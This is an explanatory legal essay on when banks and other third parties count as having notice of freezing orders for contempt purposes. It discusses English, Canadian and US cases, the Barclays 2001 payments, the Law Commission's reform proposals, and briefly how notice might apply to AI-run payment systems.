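# What counts as notice of a court order for an automated or AI-run system

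## Freezing orders, notice and contempt

A freezing order is a court order that forbids a person, called the respondent, to dispose of assets, usually before the court has decided whether the respondent owes anything. Lawyers also call it a freezing injunction or, after an English case of 1975, a Mareva injunction. Much of the order's effect is on third parties that hold the respondent's money, such as banks, payment firms and cryptocurrency exchanges. They must not knowingly help the respondent move the assets. A court can punish those that do for contempt, which means disobeying a court order or deliberately frustrating its purpose.

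Much therefore depends on what the third party knew, and when. A claimant's lawyers can email an order to a bank minutes after a judge makes it. The bank's legal department may take an hour to open the email and longer to block the account, while the payment software keeps carrying out the customer's instructions unsupervised. In January 2001, money left two companies' accounts at Barclays about two hours after the claimants had faxed the bank the freezing orders, according to the High Court's judgment in *Customs & Excise v Barclays Bank Plc* (2004). Payments are quicker now, and an AI agent (software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as payments, without approval of each step) can make them at any hour. Courts have long had to decide whether a banker knew of an order, but they have much less experience with companies that held the order only as a database entry or a message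 to a program.

### What the order does

A freezing order is meant to stop a defendant from putting its assets out of the claimant's reach before judgment. It gives the claimant no property right in them. Mr Justice Colman, the judge in the Barclays case, therefore reasoned that when frozen money leaves an account, the claimant loses some of its chance of collecting if it later wins, but nothing that it owned.

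English judges start from a standard form, the Ministry of Justice's *Model Order for a Freezing Injunction* (2025). It replaced an older form on 6 April 2025, but LexisNexis notes that the reforms were not meant to make any material change of substance, so the older cases on notice still matter. The judge usually hears the claimant alone, since a warning would give the respondent time to empty the accounts, and sets a further hearing for 7 or 14 days later. The order names a sum, normally the value of the claim plus an allowance for interest and costs, and the respondent may deal freely with anything above it. The respondent may also spend a stated amount each week on living expenses, pay for legal advice, and continue dealing with assets in the ordinary and proper course of business.

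A freeze of this kind is rarely a simple block on an account, and a bank often cannot tell from the account alone whether a payment would breach the order. The model order partly allows for this by not requiring the bank to ask what a withdrawal is for if the order appears to permit it. The bank may also set off what the respondent owes it under any facility it gave before it was notified of the order. The claimant promises to pay the bank's reasonable costs, including the cost of finding out whether it holds any of the respondent's assets.

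Freezing orders work mainly through third parties because a dishonest respondent may ignore them, while a bank has a licence and a reputation to protect. The law firm Mills & Reeve explains that claimants usually notify the banks where the respondent has accounts. They may do so before the respondent has heard anything, and the bank's duty is just as strong then. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, considered the Barclays case on appeal. According to a passage quoted in HWL Ebsworth's *A bank can be in contempt of court for breaching the terms*, Barclays would have been in contempt if it had deliberately ignored the orders and helped the companies move their money, even if the companies were still unaware of the orders.

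### What contempt can cost

Under Part 81 of the Civil Procedure Rules, an English court can punish contempt with prison, a fine or confiscation of assets. Section 14 of the Contempt of Court Act 1981 caps the prison term at two years on any one occasion, as the barristers at Albion Chambers note. The Law Commission, the statutory body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, thinks it likely that more than 100 people a year receive an immediate or suspended prison sentence for contempt of any kind (*Summary of Contempt of Court Report (Part 1) on Liability*, 2025).

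A court can seize a bank's assets for contempt, though it cannot imprison the bank. In *Z Bank v D1* (1994), which Colman recalled in the Barclays judgment, a bank had been seriously negligent and had transferred money in breach of a freezing order. The court permitted sequestration (seizure of assets) up to the amount transferred, but delayed it for a limited time so that the bank could replace the money. This indirectly restored the claimant's protection, although the claimant had no right to compensation because contempt proceedings in England exist to punish. HWL Ebsworth, an Australian law firm, reads the House of Lords decision in the Barclays case as confirming that contempt is the only sanction for a bank that has notice of a freezing order and fails to comply. If the bank did not "know", the claimant may have no recourse against it.

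### The respondent and the third party

English law treats the respondent and the third party differently. The Court of Appeal restated the rule in *FW Aviation (Holdings) 1 Limited v Vietjet Aviation Joint Stock Company* (2025), largely in Lord Oliver's words from the *Spycatcher* litigation. In that litigation, newspapers had published extracts from a book while injunctions barred other newspapers from doing so.

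The respondent's liability is strict. The claimant must prove that the order was served and that the respondent then did what it forbids. According to Albion Chambers, the act must be deliberate rather than inadvertent, but the respondent need not have intended to disobey, and a lack of that intention affects only the penalty.

The order does not bind the third party, so the third party cannot strictly "breach" it. The third party is instead liable for wilful interference with the administration of justice, and the claimant must prove that it knew of the order and intended to interfere. A court can infer that intention from the circumstances. A bank that read the order, recognised the account and paid out anyway will struggle to resist the inference, so much of the argument in practice is about knowledge. It makes no difference whether the bank was helping its customer or acting for its own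 reasons.

The VietJet appeal also bears on what the third party has to know. An airline under an injunction not to interfere with a claimant's control of four aircraft had written to the Vietnamese authorities, apparently to obstruct the aircraft's export. The claimant accepted that the letters did not breach the injunction but argued that they defeated its purpose. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument because an injunction has no purpose beyond what its terms forbid, and third parties with notice "must be able to tell from the terms" exactly what is forbidden. On that reasoning, it is harder to show that a bank knowingly breached an order if it had heard only that some order existed against the customer than if it had a copy. The model order addresses this by having the claimant promise to give a copy to anyone notified.

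The model order carries two warnings to outsiders. A penal notice on its front page is addressed to any other person who "knows of this order" and helps or permits the respondent to breach it. Paragraph 17 warns "any person notified of this order" that knowingly helping with or permitting a breach is contempt. The two terms differ slightly, because "knows" describes a state of mind and "notified" describes something that somebody did. Neither warning defines its term or identifies who within a company must be told. The form is more exact for assets abroad, where a worldwide order applies to a third party within the English court's jurisdiction only if that party has had written notice at its home or place of business there and is able to prevent the breach.

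Parliament may yet change this framework. The Law Commission recommends abolishing the old division between "civil" contempt (the respondent's kind) and "criminal" contempt (the third party's). On the law firm HSF Kramer's reading of the 2024 proposals, outsiders who help to move assets could then fall under a new head of "general contempt". This would require an intention to interfere with the administration of justice, and the Commission expressly rejected recklessness as enough. A respondent would gain a defence by proving that the breach was accidental or resulted from an innocent mistake of fact. Ignorance of the order would excuse a respondent only in narrow cases, such as when the court gave the order orally in their absence. The Law Commission (2026) still listed contempt among 18 current projects in its annual report for 2025-26.

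### The American rule

In the United States, Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs injunctions in the federal courts. Those courts have less power than English ones to freeze assets before judgment in an ordinary claim for money, but the rule on notice covers every injunction they grant. Under Rule 65(d)(2), reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, an order binds only people who receive "actual notice of it by personal service or otherwise" and who are parties; the parties' officers, agents, servants, employees or attorneys; or others "in active concert or participation" with any of them.

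The words "or otherwise" mean that a phone call or a newspaper report can be enough. But the notice must be "actual", even for the parties, whereas English law sometimes presumes that they have notice. In *Vuitton Fils v. Carousel Handbags* (1979), the luggage maker Vuitton wanted several defendants held in contempt over a sale that it said violated an injunction. The federal appeals court in New York sent the case back for a hearing on whether each of them had "actual knowledge of the terms of the injunction" and had acted in concert with Carousel, the company at the centre of the case. The requirement of concert is narrower than the English rule, so a stranger who does the forbidden act entirely on its own account may be in contempt in England but fall outside Rule 65.

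### Service, notice and wilful blindness

Lawyers use several terms for the ways a court order can reach someone, and these ways do not all have the same effect. Suppose a court has frozen the assets of a man called Hale, who has an account at a bank.

Service is delivery of an order by a method that the rules or the court allow. If the court permits the claimant to serve the bank at a particular email address, the bank is served when the email arrives there, even if nobody is at their desk. For contempt by a respondent, the English rules ordinarily require personal service unless the court dispenses with it.

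Actual notice is knowledge that the order exists, however it was gained. Suppose Hale's business partner rings the branch manager and reads the order aloud. The manager now has actual notice and cannot safely approve a transfer, even though nobody has served the order.

Constructive notice is notice that the law treats a person as having, whether or not they knew. In this example, a former customer sues the bank itself, and the court allows service by email. The message sits unopened in a spam folder while the bank moves its own assets. English law treats the bank as having had notice, because a respondent properly served by a method the court approved cannot plead ignorance except in mitigation, as the Court of Appeal held in *Cuciurean v The Secretary of State for Transport and Another* (2021). If the bank merely holds Hale's money, the same unopened email does not by itself make it a knowing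 helper.

Wilful blindness means suspecting a fact and choosing not to find out, and many courts treat it as knowledge. For example, a payments manager sees an email headed "Hale: freezing order", guesses what is in it, and tells a colleague to leave it unopened until Hale's transfer has gone. A manager who leaves the email until after lunch because the inbox is full has been careless, and under the leading English case, *Z Ltd v A-Z* (1982), carelessness by a bank is ordinarily not contempt. Both managers may leave the same trace in the bank's computer logs.

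### How sure the court must be

In England the claimant must prove contempt, whether civil or criminal, beyond reasonable doubt. This applies to the third party's intention as well as its knowledge. American federal courts require the same proof for criminal contempt, which is meant to punish, but usually require only "clear and convincing" evidence for civil contempt, which is meant to secure obedience or compensate the claimant. That standard is still higher than the balance of probabilities, which decides most civil claims. In those courts the claimant may also recover proven damages, as the court in *Vuitton* contemplated, whereas English contempt proceedings do not offer damages.

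The difference in the standard of proof matters most where the evidence is a computer record. If a log showed an order arriving at 10.02, an employee opening the message at 10.20 and a payment leaving at 10.40, an American judge might find it clear and convincing evidence that the bank knew of the order. An English judge would have to be sure, and would want to know who opened the message, whether that person understood it, and whether anyone who understood it could have stopped the payment.

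Those questions assume that somebody opened the message. In a large company, the staff who know about the order are often the wrong ones, such as a lawyer rather than the payments team. A company knows things only through people, so a court has to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's own. In other cases, a clerk or an automatic feed has entered the order in a database, but nobody has run the search on the customer's name that would bring it up. A court then has to decide whether holding the information amounts to knowing it. An AI agent is a harder case because it may receive the order, match the name to an account and have the power to stop the payment before any human has seen the document. A court would have to decide whether delivery to the agent gives notice to the company that runs it and, if the agent then pays, whether anyone has "knowingly" permitted the breach.

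## Served but not read: constructive notice and wilful blindness

A claimant can deliver an order exactly as the court directed without anyone reading it. English judges have worked out the consequences mostly in cases about protesters, where delivery can mean attaching a notice to a fence. An email in an unattended mailbox raises the same difficulty, because the claimant can prove that the order was delivered but perhaps not that anyone knew about it.

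### Notices on a fence

In March 2020 the Secretary of State for Transport and HS2 Ltd, the company building a high-speed railway, obtained an injunction against trespass on woodland near Kenilworth in Warwickshire. They did not know who was likely to enter, so Mrs Justice Andrews made the order against "persons unknown". Anyone who then entered the land without consent became a defendant by doing so.

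Nobody can hand a document to an unidentified person, so Andrews approved other methods of service. Courts have since approved forum posts and blockchain tokens for the same purpose. Under the terms set out in the High Court's *Secretary of State for Transport v Cuciurean* (2020), the claimants had to fix sealed copies of the order to posts, gates, fences and hedges, put up signs of at least A3 size, email a campaign address and advertise the order on two websites. Once they had done this, the order deemed every defendant served. A process server put 17 bundles of documents around the perimeter on 25 March and left another at the protesters' camp, in front of three men.

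Elliott Cuciurean, who objected to the railway on environmental grounds, arrived ten days later. Between 4 and 14 April he entered a fenced part of the land 12 times by climbing a three-metre hoarding or going through a gap beside it. The claimants accepted that they could not prove he had seen or read the order. He argued that he knew an order existed but not what it said. Mr Justice Marcus Smith rejected this argument, held him in contempt and imposed six months' imprisonment, suspended for a year.

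On appeal his barrister, Heather Williams, argued that service is meant to bring an order to someone's attention, so a claimant should have to prove that the approved steps had done so, or at least could reasonably have been expected to. In *Secretary of State for Transport v Cuciurean* (2021), Lord Justice Warby rejected this argument, and the other two judges agreed. Before approving a method of service, a judge considers whether it is likely to reach people, and Warby saw no reason for a second court to reassess this with hindsight. He thought Williams was in substance asking for proof of actual notice, which the earlier cases did not require.

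Warby's test requires the claimant to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it served the order and that the defendant then did at least one deliberate act that in fact broke it. "Notice" here means service. The defendant's knowledge matters later, when the court decides what to do about the contempt. On this point Warby relied on *Cuadrilla* (2020), a case about anti-fracking protesters, in which the Court of Appeal endorsed a judge's view that someone who broke an order without knowing of it should ordinarily receive no penalty.

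Marcus Smith had proposed that a defendant could have service set aside by showing that it had operated unjustly. Warby found that test too vague. He mentioned other options a defendant might have, such as asking the court to set aside the original order or to stop the contempt application as an abuse of process, but did not decide whether any of them was available.

The Court of Appeal did not need this strict rule to dismiss Cuciurean's appeal, because Marcus Smith had also found that he knew of the order, and Warby thought there was ample evidence for that finding. The head of security said staff had explained the injunction to Cuciurean on his first evening and reminded him of it on later incursions, and that he had ignored offers to explain more. Marcus Smith thought Cuciurean might well have been wilfully blind to the order's full terms, but was sure he understood that he was not to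 enter. Warby considered that enough, because a person can knowingly break an order without studying its definitions or map, provided they know that a court has banned entry to certain land and that they are entering that land. The court halved the suspended prison term to three months for reasons unrelated to notice.

### The protesters who found out at seven

Warby doubted that people would often be in contempt of an order they knew nothing about. Four years later, in *Teledyne UK Ltd v Mary Ensell & Anor* (2025), Mrs Justice Stacey dealt with two protesters who had been in that position for about two hours. They had chained themselves to a van blocking the entrance to a defence manufacturer's site in Shipley, near Bradford. Another judge had granted an injunction against such protests four days earlier, and Teledyne had followed its provisions for service in full. The protesters admitted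 contempt on the basis of that service alone.

Stacey accepted that they had not known of the injunction when they arrived at about 5am. The organisers had not mentioned it, and she observed that it would not have suited the organisers to tell nervous first-timers. Teledyne had fixed a notice to the fence, but it was dark. One of the two was also partially sighted and could not have read the notice from that distance even in daylight.

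At about 7am a security guard told them that they were in breach of a "Crown Court injunction" and in contempt of court, and asked if they wanted to read a copy. Neither answered, so he left it in a traffic cone. They couldn't reach it while chained to the van, but they could have released themselves at any time. They stayed until about 12.30pm.

The guard had named the wrong court and said nothing about prison. Stacey nevertheless held that the protesters had actual knowledge from 7am, because they had understood that a court order existed, that they were accused of breaking it, and that the consequences sounded serious. She did not need to rely on wilful blindness, because they already knew about the order when they chose not to read its details. She imposed 21 days' imprisonment, suspended for 12 months. She said the case passed the threshold for custody only narrowly, and did so mainly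 because they had carried on for five and a half hours after the guard spoke to them.

The case also exposed a disagreement about who must prove knowledge at the penalty stage. An earlier High Court decision, *National Highways v Kirin* (2023), had required defendants to prove on the balance of probabilities that they did not know of the order. Stacey thought the claimant should have to prove knowledge beyond reasonable doubt, because it bears on how serious the breach is. Her findings would have been the same either way, so her view does not settle the matter. The difference could decide the penalty for a company with incomplete email records, which under *Kirin* would have to show that probably nobody there knew of the order.

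### Actual knowledge in Canada

Canadian law considers knowledge at the earlier stage, when deciding whether there has been a contempt at all. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Carey v. Laiken* (2015) concerned a solicitor, Peter Carey. An investor, Judith Laiken, accused Carey's client, Peter Sabourin, of defrauding her, and in May 2006 she obtained an order freezing his assets. The order prohibited anyone who knew of it from disposing of the assets, and expressly covered money in trust accounts.

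A few months later Sabourin sent Carey a cheque for $500,000 without instructions. Carey put it in his trust account and used part for unpaid legal fees, which the parties had agreed the order allowed. Sabourin then told him to pay other creditors with the rest. Carey refused, explaining that this would breach the order. But after settlement talks with Laiken failed, he returned $440,000 to Sabourin at Sabourin's request. Sabourin's business later closed and he vanished. Laiken won a judgment of more than $1 million against Sabourin.

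The Supreme Court upheld the finding that Carey was in contempt. It held that contempt requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the order stated clearly what a person should or should not do, that the person actually knew of it, and that they intentionally did what it forbade. They need not have meant to disobey. If Carey misread a clear order, or relied on his own legal opinion about it, that could affect only the penalty.

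A claimant can establish the second element without an admission or a read receipt, because a court may infer knowledge from the circumstances or hold a person liable for being wilfully blind. If an employee replied to the email that carried an order and then brought a payment forward by a day, a court could infer that the employee had read the order. The Supreme Court took these rules from earlier Canadian cases but did not have to apply them, because Carey unquestionably knew of the order.

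The English and Canadian judgments use "notice" differently. The Supreme Court of Canada defines contempt as the intentional breach of a clear order of which the person "has notice", meaning actual knowledge, while Warby uses the word to mean service. A respondent who breaches a properly served order without having seen it is therefore in contempt in England, though probably without a penalty. In Canada, the same respondent is not in contempt unless the claimant can prove wilful blindness. Canadian judges also have some discretion not to find contempt, for example when the person took reasonable steps in good faith to comply.

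*Carey* is less helpful for banks. Carey argued that outsiders should be liable only if they intended to interfere with the administration of justice, and cited the English authorities for that rule. The court did not decide whether that was right, because a solicitor acting for the respondent in the same litigation is held to the same standard as the respondent and is not in the position of a stranger who happens to hear of the order.

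### What the Law Commission would change

In its consultation questions, the Law Commission (2024) proposed that a claimant should have to prove that the defendant knew the order bound them and knew the facts that made their conduct a breach. The defendant would not have needed to know the order's precise terms. This test would have changed the result for the Teledyne protesters, who would not have been in contempt before 7am.

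The final recommendations of November 2025 are closer to *Cuciurean*. The claimant would have to show that the defendant broke the order after it was served according to the rules and the court's directions. The court must also have issued a contempt warning. This would be stricter than the present law, under which a missing warning affects only the penalty, as the Court of Appeal held in *Buzzard-Quashie* (2025), which Burrows describes in *Guilty knowledge and contempt proceedings*. There is an exception for sealed orders, those carrying the court's official stamp, if a finding of contempt would not cause injustice. The exception may be wide, since claimants commonly serve sealed copies, including those on the fences at Kenilworth.

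The defendant could then escape liability by proving one of three defences on the balance of probabilities: accident, innocent mistake of fact or ignorance of the order. Misunderstanding the order's terms does not count as a mistake of fact. Ignorance is a defence only if the court gave the order orally in the defendant's absence or the order binds the whole world.

The defence of ignorance would not help a company that overlooked an email containing a written order addressed to it. The company also could not easily present its ignorance as a mistake of fact, by saying that it wrongly believed there was no order, because the limits on the defence of ignorance would then have no purpose.

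The Law Commission justifies the lower fault requirement by saying that the order has "alerted" the defendant to their obligation. That reasoning fits a defendant who has read the order, but it poorly fits one who has not opened the email containing it. The warning may not solve this problem, since the Law Gazette describes it as being on the face of the order, where a person who has not opened the order would not see it.

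The Law Commission's own announcement, *New framework to modernise contempt of court laws*, instead says that this form of contempt requires that the person "was aware that a breach would be a contempt". If that were a separate requirement, ignorance of the order would always be a defence, and a narrow defence of ignorance would be unnecessary. The longer summary lists no such requirement and places the burden of proving ignorance on the defendant, so it is probably the safer guide.

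The summary gives no example of a bank that has received a freezing order against someone else. Such a bank would most naturally fall under general contempt, the residual category, which requires intention. Recklessness (knowingly taking a risk) is not enough.

This might leave some uncertainty about wilful blindness. The payments manager who kept the email about Hale unopened was not certain there was an order, but he was trying to make sure any order failed, and a court could call that intention. Suppose instead that a manager had noticed the email's heading, thought it might be important and let the transfer run because stopping it would be a nuisance. She would have taken a risk, which looks more like recklessness.

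The Commission planned to publish Part 2 of its report in 2026, covering the matters left over from Part 1. The government will decide which recommendations to implement.

### For and against constructive notice

The main practical argument for treating service as notice is that service is much easier to prove than knowledge. A claimant can prove service with photographs, a map and a statement from the process server, all of which HS2 had. A rule that required proof beyond reasonable doubt of what respondents knew would reward them for avoiding their post. The present rule also gives respondents some protection, because one judge has to be satisfied beforehand that the method of service is likely to work and another can decline to punish if it did not.

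Contempt, however, can lead to prison. Partly for that reason, the Commission starts from the position that contempt should require an intention to interfere with justice, though it treats breach of an order as an exception. A finding of contempt also marks someone as having defied a court, which is a strange description of a person who had never heard of the order.

Withholding a penalty does not entirely answer the objection. Warby notes that a court can order a person in contempt to pay the claimant's costs, including on the more generous "indemnity" basis, and that the law treats this as compensation, not a sanction. So although he says an unaware defendant would receive no penalty, that defendant could still have to pay legal costs, which in commercial litigation can exceed a fine.

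Warby was untroubled partly because he expected the problem to be rare, which was reasonable for a wood surrounded by notices and patrolled by guards who repeated their contents. That expectation is less secure for email, where a filter can divert a message without a person ever seeing it. But a company chooses its own filters and decides who watches the mailbox, and if it is already being sued, it has good reason to watch. The case for treating delivery as notice is therefore stronger for that company than for a protester who arrives in the dark. It is weakest for a third party, which has no part in the litigation and may have had no reason to expect an order. English law roughly follows these differences in how it separates respondents from outsiders.

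### An unread inbox

Suppose a court freezes a trading company's assets and lets the claimant serve the order by emailing the company's legal mailbox, with service complete on arrival. The email arrives at 6pm on a Friday. At 8pm the company's payment software makes a scheduled transfer abroad that the order forbids. A lawyer opens the email on Monday morning.

In England the claimant can prove service, and ignorance of the order does not prevent a finding of contempt. But the act must be deliberate, and the list of ingredients Warby used includes knowledge of the facts that make the act a breach. Cuciurean did not dispute either point, so the court had no reason to consider a payment that no person chose to make that evening. The company might argue that nobody knew the transfer was happening, and the claimant would reply that the company had deliberately set up the software to make it.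 Even if the claimant won that argument, *Cuadrilla* suggests that there would be no penalty for Friday's transfer. In Canada there would be no contempt without evidence that somebody knew of the order or deliberately avoided finding out.

The answer changes if a director glances at her phone at 6.05pm, sees the words "Freezing injunction: urgent" and switches it off until the transfer has gone through. Because she chose not to read the order, a court could find wilful blindness. It could instead follow *Teledyne* and hold that she had learned the gist of the order from the heading and so had actual knowledge.

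A company that has stopped watching the mailbox is harder to classify. If the employee who used to check it left in the spring and nobody took over, the company has been careless but not wilfully blind, because wilful blindness requires suspicion of something in particular and nobody suspected that this order existed. But suppose the claimant's lawyers had written on Thursday that they were applying for a freeze, and a director had then told staff not to open legal emails over the weekend. The mailbox would look the same on Monday, with one unread message in it, but the Thursday letter and the director's instruction would prove a deliberate choice.

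The claimant's conduct may also matter. At Kenilworth the order required HS2 to check its notices at least every 28 days, and Marcus Smith could not be sure that it had. Warby held that a failure to check did not invalidate good service, but could be evidence that a defendant had not learned of the order. A serious failure might even make it an abuse to pursue the contempt application. A claimant who received an automatic reply that the mailbox was unmonitored, and did nothing more, could face a similar objection.

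A company can also learn of an order partway through a series of payments. Stacey judged the protesters mainly on what they did after 7am, and a court could likewise separate the weekend transfers from those the company allowed to continue after its lawyer had read the order.

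## Barclays, 2001: the order arrived and the payments still went out

A large bank is less likely to leave an order unread, because it receives freezing orders regularly and employs people to deal with them. But the staff who read the order may not be the ones who make the payments. In January 2001 Barclays received two freezing orders by fax on consecutive days. It acknowledged both but still let most of the money in both accounts be paid out. The resulting litigation is the leading English authority on what a bank owes a claimant whose order it fails to carry out. The courts did not decide whether Barclays was in contempt, because nobody had brought that charge.

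### Two faxes

The Commissioners of Customs and Excise, who then collected value added tax (VAT), were pursuing two companies, Brightstar Systems Ltd and Doveblue Ltd, for large unpaid bills. Both had current accounts in credit at Barclays. Colman (2004), in *Customs & Excise v Barclays Bank Plc*, decided a point of law on the assumption that the facts the Commissioners alleged were true. The times and sums are therefore assumptions rather than findings, although some come from the bank's own letters.

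On 26 January a judge froze Brightstar's assets up to £1.8 million, in an order that identified the company's Barclays account by number. The Commissioners faxed a copy to the bank at 12.33 on 29 January. In a letter dated the same day, Julie Fisher, a legal adviser at the bank, wrote that it would abide by the order and asked for £150 towards its costs. At about 14.30 the bank let three payments out of the account, totalling £1,240,570 with charges. Two days later it told the Commissioners that the cause was "operator error".

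The Commissioners' barrister argued that Barclays had sent Fisher's letter before it released the money. If so, the bank had promised in writing to obey the order and then paid out.

On 30 January another judge froze Doveblue's assets, and Barclays received the order by fax at about 11.38 that morning. Doveblue used Faxpay, a service that let customers order payments directly. Staff began changing the instructions on Faxpay to shut the company out, but £1,064,289, again including charges, left the account at about 14.00, before the change took effect. Barclays tried to recall the payments, but the receiving banks refused, saying the payments were in the ordinary course of their own customers' business.

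The Commissioners later won judgment against both companies, neither of which had defended the claim. They then obtained court orders requiring Barclays to hand over whatever was left in the accounts.

| | Brightstar | Doveblue |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the freezing order | £1,800,000 | £3,928,130 |
| Time between fax and payments | about 1 hour 57 minutes | about 2 hours 22 minutes |
| Paid out, with charges | £1,240,570 | £1,064,289 |
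| Judgment against the company | £2,285,788.98 | £3,944,095.85 |
| Left in the account | £563,124.46 | £130,630.81 |

From these figures, neither company seems to have had much money above its limit. With the payments added back, the Brightstar account held about £1.8 million, almost exactly its limit, and the Doveblue account held about £1.2 million, less than a third of its limit. The Commissioners sued Barclays for the money it had paid out, about £2.3 million in total, plus interest.

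### How Faxpay went round the freeze

A Faxpay customer sent its instructions to the bank's payment centre rather than its branch, and the centre could act on them without asking the branch. The order and the companies' payment instructions therefore reached different people, and the Commissioners' fax led to a letter from a legal adviser. For the freeze to work, somebody who knew about the order had to get a block in place at the payment centre before the customer's next instruction arrived.

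Barclays explained the Doveblue payments in two ways. In its letter of 31 January, it said the customer made the payments before staff had finished amending Faxpay. In the litigation, it admitted that Faxpay was set up to bypass its "control facility", presumably the block or warning that staff would normally place on an account. Both explanations could be true. If the usual block had no effect on Faxpay, staff would have had to change that system separately, and they may have been doing so when the money left. But the explanations involve different failings, so a court that accepted the first would ask how quickly staff had worked that morning, while one that accepted the second would ask who had designed Faxpay that way and whether they had considered frozen accounts.

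"Operator error", the explanation for Brightstar, could mean several things. The operator might never have heard of the order, might have blocked the wrong account, or might have seen a warning and overridden it. These differences did not affect the point of law Colman had to decide, but they could determine the outcome of contempt proceedings.

### No duty to the claimants

The Commissioners chose to sue for negligence, so they had to show that the bank owed them a duty of care. This was difficult because their loss was purely financial, and English courts are cautious about imposing duties to prevent such loss.

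The Commissioners argued that Barclays knew they were relying on it and that only Barclays could protect the money in the accounts. They said that taking reasonable care would have been a small burden compared with the loss that carelessness could cause. Banks already had systems for blocking accounts, could recover the cost of using them and could insure against mistakes. Barclays replied that it had not agreed to do anything for the Commissioners. It said that its duty was to the court, which had imposed it without the bank's consent, and that its letters only acknowledged receiving the order. It also compared itself to an opposing party in litigation, since opposing parties generally owe each other no duty of care.

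Colman decided in the bank's favour. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision, calling the relationship "about as proximate as one could imagine". According to HSF Kramer (2006), the court seems to have been persuaded that freezing orders would be less useful without a duty of care, and that banks could charge for their co-operation.

In June 2006 the House of Lords unanimously restored Colman's decision. Lord Bingham thought it unjust to expose a bank to a liability of millions of pounds merely because a claimant had notified it of an order it had no opportunity to resist. The sum could be far larger in another case, and nobody had paid the bank to take on the risk. Lord Hoffmann compared the order to a statute that imposes a public duty. Such a statute does not by itself allow people to sue for careless performance, and in his view a court order does not either.

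HSF Kramer concludes that a bank is not liable in damages if its compliance procedures fail. The Lords added that contempt was no "mere paper tiger", but Litigation Letter's *Freezing orders* notes that it does not compensate the claimant.

The decision leaves banks with less incentive to fix slow or badly connected systems, because claimants bear the loss from a bank's mistakes and the bank pays nothing unless its conduct amounts to contempt. Lord Bingham explained why the bank should not automatically bear the loss, but his argument does not make the claimant's loss any fairer. The Commissioners had obtained an order that named the account and delivered it about two hours before the money left.

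### Carelessness and contempt

If the Commissioners had applied to have Barclays punished for contempt, the main authority would have been *Z Ltd v A-Z*, which the Court of Appeal decided on 16 December 1981. The claimant was an overseas company that said it had been defrauded. It settled its action, but the banks that had received its freezing orders still wanted guidance on what the law required of them. They were not accused of contempt.

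According to the case summary *Z Ltd v A-Z and AA-LL*, the court held that an innocent third party had to do all it could to comply. The order also allowed a bank to break its contract with the customer, for example by refusing to honour a cheque. In a passage quoted by HWL Ebsworth, Lord Justice Eveleigh said that a third party is liable for contempt if, "knowing the terms of the injunction, he wilfully assists" the respondent to disobey it.

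Eveleigh did not think banks had a duty to ensure compliance. Such a duty could require a bank to make extensive inquiries to find out whether it held the respondent's property. If the order froze assets only up to a maximum sum, the bank might also have to add up the balances in different accounts, including accounts at other banks. He called this "an impossible situation". The Brightstar order illustrates the problem, because its £1.8 million limit covered an account at HSBC as well as the one at Barclays. Barclays could not work out from its own records how much Brightstar had left in total.

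He concluded that carelessness "or even recklessness" should not make a bank liable for contempt unless its indifference was "contumacious", meaning stubbornly disobedient. This is compatible with the court's statement that a third party must do all it can, because a bank may fail in that duty without being punished for contempt.

On this test, Barclays was probably not in contempt over Doveblue. Its staff were trying to stop the payments when the money left, so they were not indifferent. The design of Faxpay is a stronger ground for criticism. If managers had known for years that customers could use Faxpay to empty frozen accounts but had decided that a repair would cost too much, they would have been reckless, but Eveleigh would still have required something close to defiance. If the same thing had happened five times and the managers had ignored a judge's complaint about it, a court might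 well have found that their indifference had become contumacious.

Brightstar is more difficult because the bank may already have promised to comply. The letter proves that Fisher knew of the order, but not that she knew a payment was about to leave or could have stopped it. The Commissioners would have had to find one person who knew of the order and wilfully let the payment go, or persuade the court to combine Fisher's knowledge with the operator's act, if the rules of attribution for companies allowed it. Their task would have been much easier if an operator had read a warning that a court had frozen the account and overridden it to please the customer.

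The Commissioners seem to have taken a stricter view of contempt than Eveleigh did. They argued that a duty of care would add little to the burden on banks, which already had to take similar care to avoid contempt. But if carelessness is not contempt, a duty of care would have been a substantial new burden.

### The bank that thought it had to be served

Colman had found a bank in contempt about ten years before he decided the Barclays case. In *Z Bank v D1* (October 1993), a bank received notice of a freezing order and continued to operate the account. 7KBW's *Z Bank -v- D1 And Others* records that the bank believed the order applied to it only if it was named in the order or served with it. The bank was mistaken, because actual notice is enough.

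Colman threatened to seize this bank's assets unless it replaced the money. He explained why he was so severe in a passage he later quoted in the Barclays judgment. Some breaches might need no penalty, for example a single breach caused by bad legal advice, or by the negligence of those who should have instructed junior staff, after which the bank had tried to restore the position. But where "a very culpable degree of negligence" had led to numerous breaches and the loss of large sums, the court would often impose a substantial penalty.

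This conflicts less than it seems to with Eveleigh's view that carelessness is not contempt. The bank in *Z Bank* knew of the order and deliberately kept the account running, but negligently failed to find out what the order required of it. At Barclays, the people who made the payments may not have known about the order. A court can hold that a bank which knows of an order must get the law right without also holding that every bank must have a perfect system for passing messages between departments.

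Colman's example of junior staff is harder to explain in this way. If a manager reads an order but forgets to tell a cashier, who then makes a payment, no one person both knew of the order and made the payment. Eveleigh would have called this carelessness and found no contempt. Colman apparently regarded it as a contempt that might not deserve a penalty. The example closely resembles what may have happened at Barclays, but Colman gave it only as an illustration, and the bank in front of him had made a different mistake. He may also have been thinking partly of companies that are themselves respondents, whose liability does not depend on an intention to interfere with justice.

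### Moving the money to protect it

The third case involved no lost message and no dishonesty by the bank. In *Revenue & Customs Prosecution Office, R (on the application of) v Lloyds*, Mr Justice McCombe (2007) dealt with about £2 million belonging to Mr R, who was awaiting a retrial for laundering drug money. The prosecutors agreed that the money could move from a court account to Mr R's own account at a Lloyds TSB branch in Halifax. An order of December 2006 prohibited him from disposing of or dealing with his assets and identified the Halifax account by number.

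The bank's manager worried that Mr R's withdrawals from an ordinary current account would be hard to control. After discussing this with Mr R, who did not object, the bank moved most of the money into two accounts that paid more interest and were easier to police. It did not consult the prosecutors or the court. The money remained safe and earned about £37,000 in extra interest, perhaps more, which increased the sum available for the court's later confiscation order.

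The prosecutors nevertheless applied for a finding of contempt. The bank argued that it had not dealt with any asset, because money in an account is a debt that the bank owes its customer, and its debt to Mr R was the same wherever it recorded it. McCombe disagreed, because the order had identified a particular account so that the prosecutors would know where to find the money, and the bank had removed that identification. When a new official at the prosecuting authority asked in May 2007 where the money was, the bank cited client confidentiality, and getting Mr R's permission to answer took about two weeks.

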